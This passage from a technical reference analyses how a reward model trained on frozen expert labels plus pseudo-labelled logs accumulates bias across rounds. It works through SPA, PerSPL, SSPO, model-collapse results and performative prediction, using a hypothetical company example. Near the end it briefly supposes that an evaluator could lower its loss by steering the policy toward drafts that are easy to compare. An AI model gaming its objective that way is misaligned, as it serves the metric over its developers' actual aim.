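Centring by itself made almost no difference. Adding pseudo-labels lowered performance by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring, and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. The evaluator got worse without centring even though, in every run with pseudo-labels, the labelled pairs stayed in the training set with 70% of the weight, the calibration used only labelled data, and the reward model started afresh each round. Using 150 labelled Reddit pairs per user instead of 100 did not help either.

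Xu and colleagues explain the harm by scores that aren't comparable across prompts, and they put a bound on the resulting error. If m is the average of the two scores in a pair, then

$$L_{\text{cross}} \le L_{\text{label}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

where L_cross is the loss when the preferred response comes from one pair and the rejected response from another. The score gap between two such responses is the mean of the two pairs' own gaps plus the difference between their averages. That difference is positive as often as negative, so its direct effect cancels. What remains depends on its square and on the curvature of the logistic loss, which is never more than 1/4. In the example, the averages are 100.5 and 0.5, so their variance is 2,500 and the bound is useless. After perfect centring, the variance is zero.

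The measurements only partly support this explanation. On HelpSteer2, centring made the most confident tenth of the candidate pseudo-labels 2.2 percentage points more accurate. On Reddit, where leaving out centring did the most damage, centring made them 1.2 points less accurate, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Something else may also have gone wrong on Reddit once the model started to train on its own labels.

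The company's evaluator would have this problem only if the company also used the scores to decide which individual drafts are good enough to send without review, and then trained on those decisions. The frozen pairs would contain no evidence about what score a draft should need to skip review.

Even with centring, pseudo-labels added only 0.0 to 0.6 points over training on labelled pairs alone for users the model had not seen in training, and the 95% interval included zero in three of the four settings. PerSPL beat the best of seven other methods by 0.6 to 2.2 points on average across users. However, those methods never used the unlabelled pool and differed in other ways too, so the comparison with labelled pairs alone is a better measure of what pseudo-labels contribute.

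Once the scores were centred, the settings that seem most important for a frozen set had little effect. On HelpSteer2 with varied users, varying α between 0.4 and 0.9 changed accuracy by at most 0.23 points. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.5, which in practice removes the filter, reduced accuracy by 0.19 points. Xu and colleagues don't report the same test without centring, where the weight of the labels might have mattered more.

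### Logs from unfamiliar models

PerSPL's pool usually resembles its labelled data. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote the labelled responses. Two others, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo, wrote an increasing share of the logs. The ordinary task left little room for improvement, so the researchers made a fifth of the training labels wrong in every condition. Training on the labelled pairs alone gave 81.5%.

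| Logs from the two unfamiliar models | Accuracy | Gain over labelled pairs alone (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.7% | 3.21 points (2.58 to 3.82) |
| 25% | 84.6% | 3.07 points (2.31 to 3.73) |
| 50% | 83.6% | 2.14 points (1.32 to 2.90) |
| 75% | 82.7% | 1.22 points (0.57 to 1.84) |
| 100% | 82.2% | 0.66 points (0.10 to 1.18) |

The logs lost most of their value but didn't make the evaluator worse overall. The effect differed between the two groups of users, though. For new users, the gain disappeared, with the model trained only on labelled pairs scoring 82.7% and the one whose logs all came from unfamiliar models scoring 82.5%.

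The shift was also mild, since all eight models are general-purpose chatbots from about the same period. Only the logs changed, whereas in the company's loop a new policy changes both the logs and the drafts that the evaluator has to score, so old labels may also cover less of its task.

### Starting with the labels and adding pseudo-labels gradually

A developer can also change the weight of the labels during training. SSPO, the method from *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, does this in a single training run. It trains a policy on 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs and a fixed pool of 20,786 single responses. The policy is also the evaluator, and it scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant.

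At step τ, the labelled pairs have the weight

$$\gamma = \max\left(\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\; e^{-\lambda\tau}\right)$$

where n_L is the number of labelled pairs, n_U is the number of unlabelled responses and λ now sets the speed of the decay. The weight starts near 1, when the pseudo-labels are least reliable. It can fall as low as the labelled pairs' share of the data, which is 2.9% with 611 pairs and 22.7% with 6,113. At every step, the method also uses the labelled pairs in the current batch to update the threshold between good and bad responses.

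With 6,113 labelled pairs, a Mistral-7B policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 30.0% under this schedule, compared with 29.3% for a constant weight of 0.5 and 27.5% for a constant weight of 0.1. The order was the same for Llama3-8B, at 20.7%, 19.6% and 18.5%. The schedule and the constant weight of 0.5 may have done better than 0.1 because both keep unreliable pseudo-labels from dominating the early steps. However, the differences are small, and a language model judged the outputs.

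SSPO has a theorem that a suitable threshold exists, but the threshold must lie above the score of every rejected response and below the score of every preferred one. For this to hold with 95% probability in 611 pairs, the proof's bound requires the two groups' average scores to be about nine standard deviations apart, assuming both groups have the same spread. An evaluator that separated the groups this widely would almost never misjudge a response. Airbnb's evaluator disagrees with experts about one time in five, so its separation is far smaller.

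SSPO and PerSPL seem robust in tests with wrong labels, but the most extreme tests are hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues reversed up to half of the labels at random, and PerSPL's lead over MRM, its strongest competitor in that test, grew to 6.7 points. In a toy task with ten labelled pairs, half of them reversed, SSPO's accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 59.4% for the best alternative. With 100 pairs, again half reversed, SSPO's accuracy dropped to 56.3%. When half the labels are wrong, the labelled set contains no usable information about which response people prefer, so better use of the labels can't explain either method's lead.

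### Restarting the evaluator or continuing from its old weights

Even if the company discards every old pseudo-label, an evaluator that continues training from its previous weights keeps what it learned from them. Restarting training from the initial weights removes their effect.

Continuing from the old weights and restarting from a base model leave different errors. Suppose one round of training closes 80% of the gap between an evaluator's starting preference and the preference in its training data. The round 1 evaluator overrates apologies by 1 point, and the company then obtains labels without this error. If it continues from the old weights, the error falls to 0.2 points in the next round and 0.04 in the round after. If it restarts each round from a base model that overrates apologies by 0.5 points, the error is 0.1 points every time, because each restart brings back the base model's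 bias. If the base model had no preference about apologies, restarting would be the better choice because it would remove the error in one round.

If the old evaluator labelled the logs, restarting helps less, because the pseudo-labels also contain the 1-point error. So restarting can't replace checking the pseudo-labels against experts.

The pseudocode from He and colleagues updates the previous round's model, but their experiments restarted the model every round. Restarting also made the comparison with the fully labelled model fair, because each model made one pass over its data. In PerSPL, Xu and colleagues reset only a small final layer, which has about 20,000 shared weights on HelpSteer2. That layer sits on top of an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, which turns each response into 4,096 numbers and never changes, so any bias in those numbers survives every reset.

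Neither system includes a direct comparison of restarting and continuing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) report a similar comparison in *Spread Preference Annotation*. They trained a language model as a judge on a small set of labelled pairs and used its verdicts to train a policy. For the second round, they either kept this judge or made a new one by training the updated policy on the same labelled pairs. The policy trained with the new judge had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4, compared with 8.5% with the old judge. After correction for length, the rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% and 9.5%. The newer starting weights may have helped slightly, but they came from the policy rather than the earlier judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a judge's own error carries over.

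### New logs in every round, but no frozen set

PerSPL and the method of He and colleagues use fixed pools, so only the pseudo-labels change from round to round. SPA, the main method of Kim and colleagues, has a changing policy but drops the labelled pairs after the first stage. The company's rule combines a frozen set with logs from a changing policy, which none of the four systems tests.

SPA begins with 2,000 labelled pairs, which train the first model. In three further rounds, the latest model writes two responses to each of 8,000, then 20,000, then 30,000 new prompts. It labels each pair with the score

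$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_{t−1} is the probability that the latest model assigns to the response, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it before any preference training. The response whose probability has grown by the larger factor is labelled as preferred. The model then continues training from its current weights on these new pairs alone. This is the replace rule, so the 2,000 labels affect later rounds only through the weights and the pseudo-labels.

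It worked well for a few rounds. The first model won 7.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last won 21.1%. After correction for length, the rates were 9.0% and 15.4%. The corrected rate was already 16.2% after the second round, so the third brought no gain by that measure. Kim's group also found that starting with more labelled pairs still helped two rounds later, when the uncorrected rate was 11.3% with 0.8% of the dataset's labels and 23.8% with 10%. All these win rates are based on a language model's judgments of the answers, so they don't measure agreement with experts.

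The answers also grew longer. They averaged 901 characters from the starting model, 1,802 after training on the labelled pairs, and 2,150 and then 2,749 after the next two rounds. A consistent bias towards length would produce this pattern, although some of the longer answers may have been better. When Kim and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from the score, the average after two rounds fell to 2,448 characters, and the corrected win rate fell from 16.2% to 14.5%.

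SPA does keep one model fixed, the starting model, which is in the denominator of the score. To test how much this matters, Kim and colleagues took the first-round model, which had a corrected win rate of 10.6%, and labelled the second-round pairs in four ways.

| Source of the labels for round 2 | Win rate, corrected for length | Uncorrected win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own score relative to the starting model | 15.1% | 19.6% |
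| Own score relative to the previous model | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| PairRM, an unchanging external reward model | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Own probabilities without a reference | 12.8% | 12.4% |

The first two rows probably differ because the score relative to the starting model reflects everything the model has learned, including what it learned from the 2,000 labelled pairs. The score relative to the previous model reflects only the last round of training, which used pseudo-labels alone. A fixed reference model can therefore preserve some of the influence of expert labels that are no longer in the training set, but it can't correct errors in how the model has generalised from them.

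PairRM's result is surprising because it had trained on about 500,000 labelled pairs, 250 times as many as SPA used. In a separate comparison over several rounds, labels from PairRM and SPA gave similar results after the first round, but SPA's gave better results after the second. Kim and colleagues suspect that the policy's responses had become less like those PairRM had learned to judge.

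## How the ratio of expert labels to logs sets the target

In round 1, the company has one expert label for every nine logs. It can change that ratio by paying for more labels, by using fewer logs, or by giving each label more weight in training. These changes affect the evaluator differently.

### Number, proportion and weight

The company's 1,000 expert labels make up 10% of its 10,000 training examples. The expert share is the labels' weight in the training loss. It is also 10% if every example counts the same, but a developer can set it separately. PerSPL, for instance, gives labelled pairs most of the weight although they are a minority of the examples. If the company counts each expert label nine times, its 1,000 labels have as much weight as the 9,000 logs.

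More labels reduce random error. If the company doubles both its labels and its logs, the expert share is still 10%, but a chance surplus of apologies among the better drafts will typically be about 30% smaller proportionally. Counting each label twice doesn't have this effect, because it doubles the surplus too. The weight given to the labels matters for consistent bias, as the next calculation shows.

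According to *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024), synthetic data gradually dilutes outside data if the amount of outside data is fixed at the start, but the dilution stops if outside data makes up a fixed proportion of what each step adds. Copies of the original data are enough to maintain that proportion, and a frozen set of expert labels works the same way.

The share of expert labels can also vary between the small batches used within a training round. By round 10, accumulation has reduced the overall share to 1.1%, and 84% of random batches of 16 examples contain no expert label. With a 10% share, 19% of such batches contain none. A developer can prevent this by reserving places for expert labels in every batch.

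### How a constant expert share limits a consistent bias

Suppose again that each evaluator adds a consistent bias of b points in favour of apologetic drafts when it labels the logs. The company keeps its frozen expert labels at a share p in every round and gives the remaining weight, 1 − p, to the newest logs. The expert labels have no bias. The pseudo-labels have the previous evaluator's error plus b. If the new evaluator learns the weighted average of the two, its error is

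$$e_t = (1-p)\,(e_{t-1} + b)$$

With p = 10%, the error is 0.9b in round 1 and 0.9 × (0.9b + b) = 1.71b in round 2. It grows more slowly each round, because the expert labels remove a tenth of an ever larger error. Growth stops when the labels remove as much as the new logs add, which happens at

$$e^* = b\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Expert share | Error after 10 rounds | Limit | Rounds to reach half the limit |
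| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0b | b | 1 |
| 10% | 5.9b | 9b | 7 |
| 1% | 9.5b | 99b | 69 |
| 0% | 10b | none | – |

The last row shows the replace rule, which has no expert labels to counteract the bias. A 1% share of expert labels does little better over ten rounds, and the limit it guarantees is too high to be useful.

By the same formula, the company needs an expert share of at least b/(b + E) to keep the error below some tolerance E. In the earlier example, the experts put the direct draft half a point ahead of the apologetic one, and b is 0.2. The evaluator ranks the two correctly as long as its error stays below 0.5, which requires a share of at least 0.2/0.7, or 29%. The company could reach that share by limiting the logs to 2,500 per round, or by keeping all 9,000 and counting each expert label 3.6 times. At the present share of 10%, the evaluator ranks the apologetic draft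 first from round 4 on.

The expert labels can also contain an error of their own. Suppose that, by chance, the 1,000 frozen labels overrate apologetic drafts by g points. The limit then becomes

$$e^* = g + b\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The chance error g has its full effect whatever the share is, because every round reuses the same labels. Giving the labels more weight therefore reduces the effect of b but not of g, which shrinks only with more expert labels.

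### Comparison with accumulation

Unlike keeping a frozen set of expert labels, accumulating logs only slows the growth of a consistent bias. Even so, either rule can be better after ten rounds, depending on the starting numbers.

If the company had as many expert labels as logs per round, the frozen set would give a lower error from round 2 onward, starting at 0.75b compared with 0.83b under accumulation. By round 10, the error would be just below b with the frozen set and above 2b under accumulation.

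With 1,000 expert labels and 9,000 logs per round, accumulation is better than the frozen-set rule from round 2 until about round 5,400, even though its expert share keeps falling. This is because the old pseudo-labels contain less bias than the newest ones, which have 90% of the weight under the frozen-set rule.

The company can also combine the two rules. It accumulates the logs with their original pseudo-labels, but keeps the expert share at 10%. The error is then

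$$e_t = (1-p)\,a_t, \qquad a_t = a_{t-1} + \frac{e_{t-1} + b - a_{t-1}}{t}$$

where aₜ is the average error of all the pseudo-labels in round t. The average stops growing at b/p, so the limit is the same as for the frozen set with only the newest logs. However, each batch changes the average by less than the one before, so the error approaches this limit extremely slowly. At the company's numbers it would take more than a billion rounds to reach 8b.

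| Round | Frozen set plus newest logs | Accumulate | Accumulate logs, expert share held at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9b | 0.9b | 0.9b |
| 2 | 1.7b | 1.4b | 1.3b |
| 10 | 5.9b | 2.8b | 2.3b |
| 100 | 9.0b | 5.0b | 3.7b |
| 1,000 | 9.0b | 7.3b | 4.8b |
| Limit | 9b | none | 9b |

To hold the share of expert labels at 10% in round 10, the company can count each expert label ten times alongside its 90,000 logs. Or it can draw 9,000 logs at random from the pool, which keeps the amount of training constant. With either method, it must keep the old pseudo-labels unchanged, because if the newest evaluator relabels the whole pool, the last column becomes identical to the frozen-set column.

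All these figures are this reference's own calculations. The calculations assume that the bias b is the same in every round, that nothing caps the error, and that the expert labels and the logs contain the same mix of drafts. They also assume that training ends at the weighted average of the two sets of labels, which requires that the evaluator can't tell the sets apart. A large neural network might instead learn to match the expert labels on the frozen drafts and its predecessor's labels on all others, and a larger expert share would then have little effect.

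The calculation also includes only the harm that logs do. It assumes that pseudo-labels contain only an earlier evaluator's judgement, so the best expert share is always 100%. That conflicts with the results of He and colleagues, whose Llama evaluator improved greatly when they added pseudo-labelled pairs. Pseudo-labels might help by exposing the model to a wider range of responses or by smoothing out noise in the expert labels, but the formula includes neither effect. The company therefore has to weigh the calculated harm of a low expert share against any benefit it measures.

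### Labelled and unlabelled data that favour different answers

The idea that the labelled proportion determines what a model learns is older than the research on model collapse. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, proved a general version in 2003. They considered classifiers that model the inputs x as well as the classes c, and trained them by maximum likelihood on examples of which a proportion p had labels. With unlimited data, the parameters θ end up at the maximum of

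$$p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P_\theta(x,c)\big] + (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term measures how well the model fits the inputs and labels together, and the second measures how well it fits the inputs alone. If some setting of the parameters matches the true distribution exactly, that setting maximises both terms. Unlabelled examples then reduce random error without changing the target.

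If no parameter setting is exactly right, the two terms can have different maxima, because the parameters that best describe how drafts vary may not be the ones that best separate good drafts from bad. Suppose a developer has many labelled examples and a fairly accurate classifier, and keeps adding unlabelled examples until they make up almost all of the data. The classifier's parameters then approach the maximum of the second term, and if the classifier is less accurate there, the extra data have made it worse. Having many labels doesn't prevent this, because the formula includes only the proportion of examples that are labelled.

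Cozman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Adult, a standard public dataset, using a naive Bayes classifier, which wrongly assumes that features are independent within each class. Adding unlabelled records reduced the error when there were only 30 labelled ones, but increased it when the labelled set was larger. Random error is the main problem when there are few labels, and unlabelled data can reduce it. Once there are enough labels, the error from the wrong assumption matters more. *Unbiased Generative Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fox-Roberts and Rosten, 2014) still described the results of adding unlabelled data as often disappointing in practice.

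The theorem doesn't apply directly to a reward model, which predicts the experts' choice without modelling how drafts come about. Cozman and colleagues note that maximum likelihood can't use unlabelled data in such models, which include logistic regression. Pseudo-labelling makes the data usable by supplying the missing labels. The company's evaluator is therefore also trained towards two objectives, agreement with the experts and agreement with the previous evaluator, and the expert share sets their relative weight. Unlike in the theorem, the second objective changes whenever a new evaluator labels the logs, so the error in the recursion can grow to 9b, although a single round adds less than b.

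### An experiment on number and proportion

Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number or the proportion of real examples matters more. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on HelpSteer2, had it write 100,000 answers and discarded the long ones, which left 55,000. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on many mixtures, with between 128 and about 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones.

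After a suitable transformation of each, the number of real examples accounted for 59% of the variation in test loss and their proportion for 34%. These figures don't cleanly separate the two effects, because adding real examples to a fixed amount of synthetic data raises both.

With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a small amount of synthetic data lowered the loss, and about 1,024 synthetic examples worked best. With more real data than that, synthetic data almost always did harm, and removing all of it sometimes helped more than doubling the number of real examples. Likewise, in the Adult experiment, unlabelled data helped only when labels were scarce.

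The company has about 1,000 expert labels, but it shouldn't treat 1,024 as a threshold for its evaluator. Kazdan and colleagues trained a model to write answers, and a preference contains far less information than a written answer. The turning point probably also depends on the model and the quality of the synthetic data. The experiment also covers only one round, so it can't show how a bias builds up when each model trains on the previous one's output.

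### A minimum share when errors amplify

In the recursion, any expert share above zero eventually stops the error. This is because each evaluator passes on its predecessor's error unchanged and adds b. A confidence filter, however, can amplify the old error. If the pseudo-labels multiply the old error by a factor k before adding b, then

$$e_t = (1-p)\,(k\,e_{t-1} + b)$$

and the error stays finite only if (1 − p)k is below 1. For k = 1.2, the expert share must be more than 17%. At the company's 10%, the factor is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the error would eventually grow by about 8% a round until it reached the end of the scale.

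Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove a condition of this kind for models that generate data. Each round, the model trains on a frozen set of real examples and on new examples from the latest model. This is the same arrangement as the company's frozen set plus newest logs. If λ is the number of synthetic examples per real one, the process is stable when

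$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model that training could produce, α measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at that model, and L measures how much the curvature of the log-likelihood depends on the data. Retraining is stable if a model that starts close enough to the best one returns to it. Even with a perfect model class (ε = 0), stability requires λ below 1/2, which means more than two thirds of the data must be real, whereas the company's λ is 9.

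However, Bertrand and colleagues stress that their condition is sufficient and may not be necessary. For ε = 0, their set-up has an exact solution, in which each round multiplies a small error by λ/(1 + λ), the share of synthetic data, just as in the recursion. That factor is below 1 for any mixture that contains some real data. The two-thirds figure therefore comes from the method of proof, and the company shouldn't use it as a minimum.

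The theorem is more useful for showing that reusing a frozen set of real data can be enough. Earlier image experiments had suggested that developers must keep adding fresh real data. In Bertrand and colleagues' version for finite data, small errors enter in every round and add up in the same way as b does in the recursion. Errors from finite samples shrink as the dataset grows, but errors from imperfect training don't. Bertrand and colleagues call the training errors usually negligible, but these errors are the closest counterpart to an evaluator's consistent bias. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) acknowledges a similar limit, since its results cover only statistical error and all the models in its framework are unbiased.

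Bertrand and colleagues tested the theory on 50,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 70,000 photographs of faces. They kept all the real images in every round, continued training from the previous weights, and added up to one synthetic image per real one. EDM, a diffusion model, stayed stable on CIFAR-10 at every ratio they tried, but on faces it was stable only with fewer than half as many synthetic images as real ones. Training on synthetic images alone made every model progressively worse. Real images made up at least half of the data in every mixture, so these experiments don't show what happens when they make up only 10%.

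### Whether 1% of synthetic data is enough to do harm

Some papers report that a tiny amount of synthetic data causes model collapse, and others that a tiny amount of real data prevents it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, make the best-known claim of the first kind. They study one round of linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, in which the synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule. For n examples with d features, label noise of variance σ² and a real share p, the test error is approximately

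$$\text{Error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + (1-p)^2 c^2$$

where c² is the average squared difference between the labels that the right rule and the wrong rule would give. The first term is random error, which vanishes as n grows. The second is the square of (1 − p)c, which is one round of the recursion with c in place of b. It doesn't depend on n, so more data of the same composition can't bring the error below it.

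Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and write in the first version of their paper that 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause it. *Context Collapse* cites the result with 0.1%, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion can induce collapse. Any fixed fraction of synthetic data leaves some error that more data can't remove, so neither percentage is a threshold, but the size of that error depends on the fraction. If d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, a synthetic fraction of 1% leaves a permanent error of 0.0001, and the random error doesn't fall to that level until there are a million examples. With 90%, as in the company's case, the permanent error is 0.81, while the random error at 10,000 examples is 0.01.

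*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses repeated fits of normal distributions and concludes that even 1% of real data changes the qualitative picture. This appears to contradict the previous claim, but the recursion shows how both can be true. If 1% of the weight is on logs, the error settles at about 0.01b. If 1% is on expert labels, it settles at 99b. The two claims establish only that the error doesn't reach zero in the first case or grow forever in the second, not whether the company's evaluator will be accurate enough.

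The result is also consistent with the theorems on accumulation, which cover only random noise, so c shrinks as the batches grow. Dohmatob and colleagues keep c fixed, which is closer to the company's case, where the bias is systematic.

The experiments agree with the formula within the range they tested. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, with some labels from another network, extra data eventually stopped helping unless the synthetic fraction was close to zero. When they trained GPT-2 models on children's stories, moderate amounts of high-quality synthetic data slowed the improvement. They expect the improvement to stop at some point, but the experiment didn't show this.

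Giving synthetic data less weight when mixing it with real data lowers the permanent error, but only a weight of zero removes it. In a simulation with 10,000 real examples and 100 features, the best weight was close to zero.

Mixing in real data over several rounds works better. Each round's trained model labels the next synthetic batch, and the initial squared discrepancy shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)²ᵗ, where p is the share of real data and t is the number of rounds. With 10% real data, 12% of the squared discrepancy is left after ten rounds. This assumes that no new bias enters along the way, so expert labels can gradually remove an old bias, such as one from the company's first evaluator, but not a bias that returns every round. When Dohmatob and colleagues simulated five rounds with half real and half synthetic data, the result was still worse than training on the real half alone.

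### Whether a single expert label can be enough

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) go even further in *Lost in Retraining*, finding that one data point from outside can prevent model collapse, even as the model's own data grow without limit.

Their mathematics covers exponential families, a broad class of standard statistical models. The simplest example is a yes/no frequency. Suppose experts prefer the apologetic draft in 40% of pairs, and the evaluator has to learn this. In each round, it trains on M pseudo-labels, which its predecessor draws at random with the frequency it has learned. The estimate changes slightly each round by chance. If it ever reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there, because all later pseudo-labels will be the same. Jangjoo and colleagues show that this always happens eventually. An evaluator that starts at 40% has a 40% chance of ending up at 100%, where it always prefers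 the apologetic draft. The number of rounds before the estimate gets stuck grows in proportion to M, so with 9,000 logs it would take thousands.

Now suppose that m new expert labels arrive in every round. The estimate can always move away from 0% or 100% again, and over many rounds it visits different values with a probability density proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

where θ is the model's parameter and D measures how far the model is from the distribution q that supplies the expert labels. The number of pseudo-labels, M, doesn't appear. With more logs, each round adds less random drift, and this exactly compensates for the smaller influence of the expert labels. In a simulation of ten million rounds, with 50 self-generated examples and one outside data point in each, the model didn't collapse and the spread of its parameter matched the formula.

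But avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't make an evaluator accurate. In the yes/no example, the formula gives the estimate a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{2m+1}}$$

where q is now the true frequency. For q = 40% and one label per round, that is 28 percentage points. The evaluator would be right on average, yet it would spend about 36% of the rounds above 50%, preferring the wrong draft. To bring the standard deviation down to 5 points, the company would need about 48 new labels in every round.

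The outside data also have to be new. If the company reused one frozen label, "the apologetic draft is better", the estimate would drift to 100% and stay there. Regularisation can sometimes prevent collapse without outside data, but the penalty then determines where the model settles. For models of counts, Jangjoo and colleagues show that one common form of regularisation still lets the model collapse to zero, while a small amount of outside data prevents this.

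The result depends on the errors averaging to zero. With one expert label and 9,000 logs per round, the expert share is about 0.01%, so a consistent bias of b would push the error toward a limit of 9,000b. More logs don't matter for the random drift that Jangjoo and colleagues study, but they raise this limit proportionally. To keep the error from exceeding b, the company would have to give its expert labels at least as much weight as all the logs combined.

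## When the policy moves away from the frozen labels

The calculation of the expert share assumed that the expert labels and the logs contain the same mix of drafts. With a frozen set, this assumption gets less realistic every round, because the experts labelled drafts from the first policy and training keeps changing how the policy writes.

### The expert share within each style

Suppose the experts' 1,000 pairs all contain replies written in paragraphs, and the policy now writes 80% of its pairs as numbered steps. Each round then brings 7,200 pairs in steps and 1,800 in paragraphs. Expert-labeled pairs are still 10% of the total, but they make up 36% of the paragraph pairs (1,000 of 2,800) and none of the step pairs.

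Suppose too that the evaluator learns how much an apology is worth in each style independently of the other. As before, each evaluator adds a bias of b in favour of apologies when it labels the logs. The recursion from the previous section then applies to each style, using that style's expert share.

| Style | Expert labels | Logs per round | Expert share | Error after 10 rounds | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
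| Paragraphs | 1,000 | 1,800 | 36% | 1.8b | 1.8b |
| Numbered steps | 0 | 7,200 | 0% | 10b | none |
| Average over the logs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 8.4b | none |

With the same overall share and an even mix, the error after ten rounds was 5.9b and could never exceed 9b. If b is 0.2 and the experts score the direct draft half a point higher than the apologetic one, the evaluator always ranks paragraph replies correctly, because its error on them stays below 0.36. For numbered steps, it ranks the apologetic draft first from round 3 on, just as it would under replacement.

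Giving the frozen labels more weight doesn't help. Counting each of them nine times raises the overall share to 50% and the share for paragraphs to 83%, but the share for numbered steps stays at zero. A few labels on the new style don't help much either. If 100 of the 1,000 expert labels were on numbered steps, the share there would be 1.4% and the error after ten rounds would be 9.3b instead of 10b. Keeping the error below half a point requires a share of 29%, or 2,880 expert labels on numbered steps at equal weight.

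The company can calculate these shares only for differences it knows about. For other differences, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, recommends watching for several warning signs, including changes in the distribution of scores and outputs with unusually high rewards but weak independent support.

### If the evaluator generalises from one style to the other

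A real evaluator probably doesn't learn the value of an apology separately for each style. If it learns one value for both styles, the labels on paragraphs also correct its verdicts on steps, but the pseudo-labels on steps also distort its verdicts on paragraphs. The middle row of the next table sets the preference in each style to the average of what that style's data imply and what all the data together imply.

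| What the styles share | Paragraphs, after 10 rounds | Steps, after 10 rounds | Paragraphs, limit | Steps, limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8b | 10b | 1.8b | none |
| Half | 5.0b | 6.9b | 9b | 12.6b |
| Everything | 5.9b | 5.9b | 9b | 9b |

Any sharing stops the error on steps from growing without limit. But it raises the limit on the error for paragraphs from 1.8b to 9b, because 1,000 expert labels now have to offset the bias from all 9,000 logs instead of 1,800.

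The table keeps b the same for both styles. An evaluator that judges unfamiliar drafts well would start with a smaller b, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language-model judge estimated how likely a policy's answers were to be correct. The judge's calibration data contained none of the policy's answers, yet the gap between its average reward and the true accuracy stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 through 100 training steps. However, that study used an answer key to determine correctness, which is a steadier standard than a preference about apologies.

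*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges that had trained on responses from one generation of models. Most had difficulty with responses from newer models, while responses from older models were relatively easy. A frozen set puts an evaluator in the harder of these two positions. (In the PerSPL test with unfamiliar models, too, the logs lost most of their value.)

### Models that change their own training data

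Statisticians have a general theory of retraining on data that the model has influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a higher interest rate for that reason and so makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the data that appear after the bank deploys a model with parameters θ, retraining repeats the step

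$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where ℓ is the loss on an example z. A model is at a stable point if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. It is at the optimal point if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would produce.

For example, suppose a feature x is either 1 or −1, the model predicts that an outcome has probability ½ + θx, and its actual probability is ½ + μx + εθx. The last term is the model's influence on the world. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When x = 1, the model at the stable point predicts 75%, and the outcome occurs 75% of the time.

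The optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, where the model predicts 83% but the outcome occurs only 77% of the time. The model's expected squared loss is still slightly lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its influence makes the outcome less random.

An evaluator could similarly lower its loss by steering the policy towards drafts that are easy to compare, which isn't what the company wants. The stable point is closer to the company's aim because, if experts label the data, the evaluator's target there is tied to expert judgement in the sense defined earlier.

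Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change, β limits how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to changes in the data or the parameters, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth or less. If the loss isn't too sensitive to individual examples, the stable point is also close to the optimal one, at a distance at most proportional to ε/γ.

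If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A policy might react to an evaluator almost as abruptly, since a tiny change in two drafts' scores can reverse which one the policy should prefer.

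The company can't check the condition for a neural network, whose loss generally lacks the required curvature. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a result that holds however the data change in response to the model, but the result applies to a mixture of models rather than a single one.

### When the labels also come from the model

The bank's model may influence whether a borrower defaults, but the label still records what the borrower did. The company's evaluator produces its own labels. In the small example, this means setting μ to 0 and ε to 1, so that the outcome occurs exactly as often as the model predicts. Retraining then leaves θ unchanged whatever its value, so every evaluator is at a stable point, including one that always prefers the wrong draft.

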